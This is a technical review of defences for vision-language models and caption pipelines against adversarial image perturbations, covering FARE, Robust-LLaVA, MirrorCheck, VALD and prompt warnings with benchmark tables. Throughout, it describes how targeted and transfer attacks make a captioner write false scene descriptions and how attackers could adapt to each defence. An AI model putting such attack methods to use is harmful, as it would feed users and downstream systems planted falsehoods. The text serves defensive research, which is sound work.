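Adversarial training makes a network more robust by generating a new attack on each training image and training the network on the result. An earlier method, TeCoA, did this to CLIP's image encoder, training it to match attacked ImageNet photographs with the right class names. This has two drawbacks for a vision-language model. First, the training protects distinctions between ImageNet's 1,000 classes and may distort others. Second, TeCoA's loss depends only on the direction of the feature vector. If training changes an image's features from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the direction and the loss stay the same, but a connector trained on the original features receives values twice as large.

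Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided both problems with a method they call FARE. It uses no labels or text, and trains the encoder to minimize

$$L(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder in training, $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $x$ is an unaltered image and $z$ is any version of it within the perturbation budget. At each training step, PGD searches for the $z$ whose features are furthest from the original features of $x$, and training then updates $\phi$ to reduce that distance. In the example above, the loss would be at least 9 + 16 = 25.

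The original encoder's features are the target even for unaltered images, because $z$ can be $x$ itself. If the loss is small, the new encoder gives the connector almost the same input as the old one did. A defender can therefore replace the encoder and leave the connector and the language model alone. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most

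$$\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\left(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\ \|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2\right)}$$

For features of length 10 that move by 0.5, the limit is 0.1. The training took two passes over ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

The 2024 results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show the trade-off. Both hardened encoders trained with a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | COCO captions, unaltered | COCO captions, 4/255 | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, 4/255 |
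|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE was no more robust than TeCoA on VQAv2, but it kept five more points of accuracy on unaltered images. In OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, the same encoder raised accuracy at 4/255 from zero to 21.0%.

Schlarmann and colleagues concluded that, with FARE, a third party could no longer make LLaVA output a chosen sentence by imperceptibly changing an image. Their tests supported this for changes of up to 4/255. But when Malik and colleagues ran a targeted attack for 10,000 steps at 8/255, it largely succeeded against FARE.

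Later methods keep the replaceable encoder and refine the training, but two years of this work have brought small gains. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, point out that FARE penalizes a shift in the features equally in all directions. Their method penalizes it more in directions that change how well the image matches a text, which they estimate by slightly varying the input to CLIP's text encoder. Under attack at 2/255, LLaVA scored 73.5 on COCO captions with their encoder, compared with 70.1 with FARE, and 51.1% on VQAv2, compared with 50.7%. Another successor, described in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), beat FARE at 8/255 by an average of 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 on question answering.

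### Starting from a robust encoder

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argue that the gains are small because methods like FARE must stay so close to the original features. They took encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained from the start on web-scale data, then on ImageNet, and trained LLaVA to work with them. On COCO captions under attack at 4/255, their best model scored 76.6, compared with 35.1 for FARE. But it was worse at reading text in images, scoring 24.3% on unaltered TextVQA images, compared with 33.4% for FARE and 44.1% for the standard encoder.

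The June 2026 study by Malik and colleagues suggests that the ImageNet stage caused much of this loss. They compared two encoders of the same size, one trained with that stage and one without it. On unaltered TextVQA images, LLaVA scored 21.0% with the ImageNet-stage encoder, 42.3% with the other, and 42.9% with standard CLIP. The encoder without the ImageNet stage was also more robust than the one with it. Presumably, learning ImageNet's class names rarely requires an encoder to keep fine detail such as letters.

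For their main tests, they used a smaller encoder, the same size as CLIP's, without the ImageNet stage. In a further version, they also trained LLaVA's connector and language model on attacked images. The table shows accuracy on 500 OK-VQA images. The last column shows accuracy under their stronger attack, which is against several correct answers.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
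|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 56.3% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 52.4% | 22.9% | 8.1% |
| Robust from the start | 53.8% | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 52.7% | 37.2% | 31.4% |

The last two rows are a clear improvement, but even 31.4% is barely above the 30.1% that PICa got with no description of the image.

Training LLaVA on attacked images helped only because the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP, the same training lowered accuracy on unaltered OK-VQA images from 56.3% to 37.6%, and accuracy under the stronger attack was only 0.2%. The later parts of the model have little to learn from when an attack destroys the features they receive from the encoder.

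Neither of the last two versions leaves LLaVA's language model frozen. A new encoder with different features needs a new connector, and LLaVA's usual training adjusts the language model along with the connector.

### The cost on ordinary images

Every hardened encoder in the June 2026 study's main comparison lowered LLaVA's average accuracy on unaltered images. The size of the loss depends on the task. POPE, in the last column, tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture.

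| Encoder in LLaVA | VQAv2 | TextVQA | COCO captions | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 75.5% | 42.9% | 121.3 | 86.4 |
| FARE | 67.1% | 31.0% | 108.7 | 77.1 |
| Robust from the start | 72.4% | 39.0% | 120.3 | 83.4 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 67.6% | 36.3% | 112.8 | 84.8 |

FARE's nine-point loss on POPE matters for a caption pipeline because an object that the captioner hallucinates misleads the language model as much as one that an attacker plants.

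Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. If hardening loses $a$ points on unaltered images and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy when the share of attacked images exceeds

$$p=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

On OK-VQA at 8/255, without the stronger attack, FARE loses 3.9 points on clean images and gains 14.8 on attacked ones, so more than 21% of images would have to be attacked for the gain to outweigh the loss. For the encoder that was robust from the start, the threshold is about 8%. Few systems are attacked that often. But attackers choose which pictures to alter, and a wrong answer about a product someone is about to buy does more harm than an average benchmark mistake, so a defender may reasonably accept the loss even when attacks are much rarer.

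### Would this protect a caption pipeline?

A caption pipeline has an advantage here over a trained-connector model because its language model receives only text. A defender can therefore retrain the whole captioner and leave the language model frozen. If LLaVA were the captioner, the full method of Malik and colleagues would count as a defence for a frozen language model, because it would retrain only the captioner.

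Those captions would still be poor under a strong attack. At 8/255, the stronger attack lowered LLaVA's score on COCO captions to 1.6 with standard CLIP and 17.9 with FARE. The most robust version scored 56.2, half its score on unaltered images.

Older pipelines such as Img2LLM use BLIP, but a limited search found no test of a BLIP-type captioner with a hardened encoder. FARE's published weights are for CLIP and wouldn't fit BLIP, which has its own image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues say their objective suits any model with an intermediate layer that links images and text, so a defender could apply it to BLIP's encoder, using the original BLIP features as the target.

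Two results give mixed evidence on whether that would work. Cui, Guan and Zhang hardened the image encoder of CoCa, a model trained both to write captions and to match images with texts. Under attack at 2/255, CoCa's top-ranked caption for a COCO image was correct 42.2% of the time, up from 3.3%, while its score on unaltered images fell only from 62.9% to 60.0%. However, they tested how well CoCa picks captions from a collection, not how well it writes them.

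*AI Safety in Practice* (2024) applied adversarial training to a captioner made of a standard image encoder and GPT-2. Training only the encoder, with GPT-2 frozen, made the captions significantly worse, apparently because GPT-2 couldn't adjust to the changed features. FARE might avoid this problem because its loss penalizes that kind of change. Training only GPT-2 worked about as well as training both parts. This seems to conflict with the collapse that Malik and colleagues saw when they trained LLaVA around a fragile encoder, unless the attacks on the captioner were much weaker.

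If a hardened encoder worked in BLIP, it could also protect Img2LLM's patch selection and caption filter, which rely on BLIP's image-text matcher. Parekh describes this matcher as combining the image features and the text in another network, so the limit that Schlarmann and colleagues proved for cosine similarity doesn't cover it. A defender would have to measure whether the filter still accepts true captions.

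Hardening the image encoder should help most against attackers who lack the captioner's weights. Malik and colleagues computed adversarial images on a LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder, using a perturbation limit of 8/255, and gave them to a LLaVA with the FARE encoder. The FARE version scored 66.3% on VQAv2, within a point of its accuracy on unaltered images, while the original model's accuracy fell to 32.8%. Most transfer attacks in this literature use standard CLIP encoders as surrogates, but FARE's weights are public, so an attacker could add FARE to the surrogates.

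A defender also has to harden every image encoder the system uses. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA only a robust encoder, it scored 34.0% on OK-VQA under attack at 8/255. When they added standard CLIP as a second encoder, accuracy on unaltered images rose by five points, but accuracy under attack fell to 11.7%, about the same as with standard CLIP alone. A pipeline that put captions from a hardened and an unhardened captioner into the same prompt might have the same weakness.

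## Can the text side detect or withstand a false description?

Some attacks succeed even against a hardened encoder, so false captions can still reach the language model. A defender can test a caption before passing it on, either by turning it back into a picture or by comparing it with other captions of the same image.

### Drawing the caption

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, describe a detector that works in three steps. The captioner describes the image, an image generator such as Stable Diffusion draws a new picture from the description, and an image encoder compares the two pictures. If $x$ is the input image, $t$ the description, $G$ the generator and $f$ the encoder, the detector flags the image when

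$$\cos\big(f(x),\,f(G(t))\big)<\tau$$

If an attacker makes the captioner describe a bar as a kitchen, the generator draws a kitchen, and the similarity should fall below the threshold $\tau$. A more elaborate version picks the generator and several encoders at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights, so an attacker can't prepare for one particular combination.

The table gives the accuracy of this version and two simpler checks against the transfer attack of Zhao and colleagues. Half of the 2,000 images were unaltered, so guessing would score 50%.

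| System | Kind | MirrorCheck | Caption compared directly with the image | Answers of five models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Captioner | 93% | 61% | 66% |
| Img2LLM | Caption pipeline | 90% | 56% | 61% |
| UniDiffuser | Joint image-text generator | 95% | 59% | 68% |
| BLIP-2 | Trained-connector model | 94% | 62% | 70% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Trained-connector model | 67% | 51% | 57% |

Against the query attack on Img2LLM, MirrorCheck's accuracy was 92%.

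Comparing the image directly with its description in CLIP did little better than guessing. Fares and colleagues avoided this method because such models treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. That would explain why the comparison missed errors about who is doing what, but not why it missed captions of an entirely different scene. Perhaps the attack had already moved the image's CLIP embedding towards that of the false description. Img2LLM's match filter has a similar weakness because it uses the same network as the captioner.

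Zhao and colleagues found that transfer attacks barely moved Img2LLM's answers towards the target. But in MirrorCheck's tests of Img2LLM with one encoder, the average similarity between the input and the drawn picture fell from 0.68 for unaltered images to 0.48 for attacked ones. Such an attack may therefore erase the true content without planting the target. Alternatively, MirrorCheck may have computed its attacked images on BLIP's own encoder, which would make the attack stronger.

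Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, and false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose the detector misses 10% of altered images and flags 10% of unaltered ones, and an attacker has altered 100 of 10,000 images. The detector catches 90 of the altered images but also flags 990 unaltered ones, so only about 8% of the images it flags were altered.

The check takes about 15 seconds per image: five to generate a picture from the text and ten to compare it with the original. Generating the picture in 10 steps instead of 50 cuts the total to 1.2 seconds but makes detection slightly worse. Img2LLM writes 100 captions, and generating a picture for each at the slower setting would take more than eight minutes, so a defender would have to pick a few. Generating one picture from the final answer instead would be quicker, but a one-word answer such as "bartender" doesn't describe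 most of the scene.

Fares and colleagues tried an adaptive attack with UniDiffuser as the captioner and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker knew the whole system, used a small trained network as a smooth substitute for the text step, and averaged over the random choices. With seven or more encoders, MirrorCheck still detected over 98% of these attacks, but the test used only ten pairs of images and targets. The result is also suspiciously good, because accuracy against the ordinary transfer attack on UniDiffuser was only about 91% with seven encoders. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so an adaptive attack that is easier to detect probably wasn't optimized well.

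MirrorCheck also relies on its encoders not being fooled by the altered image, since it uses them to compare that image with the drawn picture. If the encoders place the altered bar photograph near pictures of kitchens, the drawn kitchen will match it. The ten encoders in the adaptive test were all versions of CLIP, and newer attacks such as M-Attack and 0-Attack are designed to fool several CLIP encoders at once. The targeted tests also used randomly chosen captions, which usually describe a different scene. A caption that changes only the colour of a jacket would presumably be much harder to detect.

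### Comparing captions of distorted copies

The weak result on MiniGPT-4 was not typical of every detector. Three methods that distort the image and compare the model's responses were 80–85% accurate on the same attack. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, build on this approach and also try to recover a correct caption. Their defence has four stages:

1. It makes ten distorted copies of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression. If the copies' features stay close enough to the original's, the system accepts the ordinary caption and stops.
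2. If not, the captioner describes the original and all ten copies.
3. The system compares the captions with one another, and accepts the original caption if they agree.
4. If they disagree, a language model reads all the captions, without the image, and writes a new one from the details that most of them support.

For the third stage, VALD converts each caption into a vector and calculates the similarity $S_{ik}$ between every pair. It then turns each caption's similarities into proportions and measures how much they differ from those of every other caption:

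$$Q_i(k)=\frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_m S_{im}},\qquad D_{ij}=\sum_k Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

The system treats the image as attacked if any $D_{ij}$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose two captions describe a snowy bench and a third describes a beauty product. The bench captions have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the product caption. $D$ is then about 0.005 between the bench captions and 1.5 between a bench caption and the product caption.

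The tests used small trained-connector models as captioners and a budget of 16/255. The caption score measures similarity to a human caption, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Captioner | Images | Score without defence | Score with VALD | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unaltered | 0.722 | 0.723 | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attack of Zhao and colleagues | 0.268 | 0.716 | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.673 | 99.5% |
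| Qwen3-VL-4B | Unaltered | 0.723 | 0.723 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Attack of Zhao and colleagues | 0.534 | 0.711 | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | M-Attack | 0.484 | 0.689 | 95.5% |

The lowest detection rate in any test was 91.2%, for a third attack on Qwen3-VL-4B. Running all four stages on every image raised Qwen3-VL-4B's scores under attack by at most 0.002, so the missed images were mostly failed attacks. LLaVA with the hardened FARE encoder scored 0.517 under M-Attack, worse than VALD, but FARE was trained with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

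A false alarm slows VALD down but doesn't block the image or make its caption worse. An image that passes the first stage takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 without a defence, while one that goes through all four stages takes 22.9. When 5% of images were attacked, the average was 3.8 seconds, and 57% of the flagged images were real attacks. The threshold depends on the type of image, and when it was set on COCO, VALD flagged more unaltered photographs from another collection.

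The tests included no attack designed against VALD, but M-Attack suggests how one could work, because its perturbations are already designed to survive cropping. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops as distortions, the score under M-Attack was 0.359, the same as with no defence. With only blurring, it was 0.707. An attacker could prepare for all four kinds of distortion by averaging over them.

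Using more copies doesn't always help. Under M-Attack, the score rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. Kadvil and colleagues suggest that when many captions repeat an error, the language model stops treating it as an exception. Even without a targeted error, most captions of one noisy image showing two motorcycles mentioned three motorcycles, and so did the final caption.

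The last stage is close to a caption pipeline, since an unchanged language model, Gemma-3-27B, works from descriptions alone. It can recover from a false caption because it can compare it with better ones. But merging captions can also remove details needed for question answering, which these scores may not reflect. In one example, the language model left out a bird on a snowy bench because only a few of the captions mentioned it. If the bird was there, the merged caption would not help a user who asked about it. Img2LLM instead keeps captions with rare details.

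### Asking other captioners

A defender could also compare captions from different models. A simple version of this check, included in the table above, passed the image to five vision-language models and flagged it if their responses differed significantly. It was only 57–70% accurate. Models may describe the same unaltered picture in different words, which causes false alarms, and an altered picture may fool several of them in the same way.

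How often the same altered image fools several captioners depends heavily on their image encoders. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues took COCO images altered to attack one version of LLaVA and tested them on other versions with the same language model but different encoders. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the scores measure agreement with human captions.

| Encoder used to compute the attack | Score with standard CLIP | Score with FARE | Score with an encoder trained to be robust from the start |
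|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126.5 | 117.3 | 110.4 |
| Standard CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 104.6 |

Sharing a language model did not make the attacks transfer. An attack computed on standard CLIP ruined the captions produced with that encoder but hardly affected the others, so comparing the captions would have exposed it. But an attack computed on FARE, a modified CLIP encoder, also did much of its damage when used against standard CLIP. Comparing two captioners may therefore offer little protection if their encoders are the same or related, even if their language models differ. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, for example, use the same CLIP encoder.

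Comparing captions from captioners with different encoders helps less if the attacker targets all of them. A targeted attack that succeeds on every captioner makes them describe the same false scene, so their agreement would wrongly reassure the defender. An untargeted attack is easier to detect by comparing captions, because the captioners may make different mistakes.

Whether the system compares the captions or simply combines them also matters. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tested a trained-connector model with two encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP. They altered only the image that went to DINOv2 and gave CLIP the original, but the caption score still fell from 113.8 to 6.0. A system that compared separate captions from the two encoders could have detected the conflict. A caption pipeline with two captioners therefore seems safer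 if it checks their captions against each other before putting both in the prompt.

### The dispute over prompt warnings

Adding a warning to the prompt takes almost no extra computation, and it looked very effective in the first results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked LLaVA-7B on 1,000 COCO images with a budget of 8/255. When they put "Given image could be adversarially perturbed" before the request for a caption, the caption score under PGD rose from 22.8 to 101.6, not far below the 119.0 for unaltered images with the ordinary prompt.

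They also tried a sentence stating that the image was perturbed, a random string of characters, and an unrelated sentence about clouds over a forgotten city. The table includes their results under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The last column comes from a 2025 retest by Malik and colleagues, who used a stronger attack and a similar LLaVA model.

| Added to the prompt | Unaltered | PGD | Auto-PGD | Stronger attack, 2025 |
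|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 119.0 | 22.8 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| The image could be perturbed | 112.8 | 101.6 | 91.5 | 3.1 |
| The image is perturbed | 64.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 3.1 |
| Random string | 120.9 | 105.4 | 94.6 | 2.6 |
| Unrelated sentence | 108.0 | 97.1 | 88.5 | 3.1 |

The random string worked better than the warning, so the improvement can't have come mainly from the warning's meaning. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to their inputs when they struggle to relate those inputs to one another. A simpler explanation is that the attack depended on the prompt. The researchers appear to have computed each altered image with the original prompt and then reused that image with the other prompts. Any change in wording would then give the model a prompt for which the attacker hadn't prepared the image.

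Their question-answering results fit this explanation. On VQAv2, the researchers gave warnings only to another language model, which rewrote the question for LLaVA-7B. This raised LLaVA's accuracy under PGD from 27.1% to 58.8%. Asking the other model to rephrase the question without mentioning an attack raised accuracy almost as much, to 58.0%.

The retest used a stronger attack that was harder to disrupt. Auto-PGD had tried to suppress one human caption, while the stronger attack tries to suppress several and then retries the images on which it failed. Suppressing several captions probably forces the perturbation to damage the picture's content in general, whereas a perturbation aimed at one caption can exploit the exact wording of the prompt and that caption.

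This difference does not show in the scores without any addition to the prompt. Those scores were both low, at 12.5 under Auto-PGD and 2.0 in the other case, but a few extra words raised the first to about 90 and barely changed the second. If the 2025 retest also recomputed the attack for each prompt, the attacker would have known the new wording, which would explain part of the gap.

A second retest, in June 2026, also found only marginal gains for LLaVA with a standard encoder. Malik and colleagues attribute the earlier success to the weaker attack. Prompt changes do help somewhat when the encoder is robust. In the 2025 tests, the warning raised the best robust model's score from 46.6 to 54.5, but the sentence about clouds raised it to 58.2. Even there, the warning's meaning doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

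### Warning a language model that has no image

In a caption pipeline, a warning to the language model comes too late to disrupt the attack, because the captioner has already written its caption from the altered image. A defender could instead warn a captioner that accepts instructions, such as Qwen2.5-VL, but that would repeat the LLaVA experiments.

A warning can change how much the language model relies on the caption. But with only one caption and no image, the model has little reason to prefer any other answer, so if it distrusts the caption, it can only refuse to answer or guess. Suppose a pipeline answers 60% of questions correctly from true captions, 15% from planted false ones and 33% by guessing. If a warning made it ignore every caption and guess, accuracy would fall by 27 points on unaltered images and rise by 18 on attacked ones. The warning would raise overall accuracy only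 if more than 60% of images were attacked.

A warning makes more sense when the prompt contains other evidence, such as a product title or captions of distorted copies. VALD's final prompt includes a warning that the original image may have been attacked and an instruction to prefer details that the other captions confirm. Kadvil and colleagues did not test the captions without this warning, so the warning's own effect is unknown.

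### Training on varied descriptions

Research on text-centric alignment, from 2024 and the AAAI 2025 conference, also uses systems that convert images and other inputs into text. The researchers vary the descriptions during training to make the model that reads them more robust to changes in their form. They test it with noisy, reordered and missing inputs, but not with perturbations computed to make a captioner write something false.

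Success on those tests may not carry over to attacks. Noise tends to make a description incomplete or inconsistent, and a model can learn to rely on what remains. An attacker can produce a fluent, consistent description of a scene that isn't there, which gives the model no inconsistency to correct. The method also requires training the model that reads the descriptions, so that model is no longer frozen. A defender could keep the main language model frozen by training a separate model to rewrite the captions, but the rewriting model would still need other evidence about the picture to recognize a plausible false caption.
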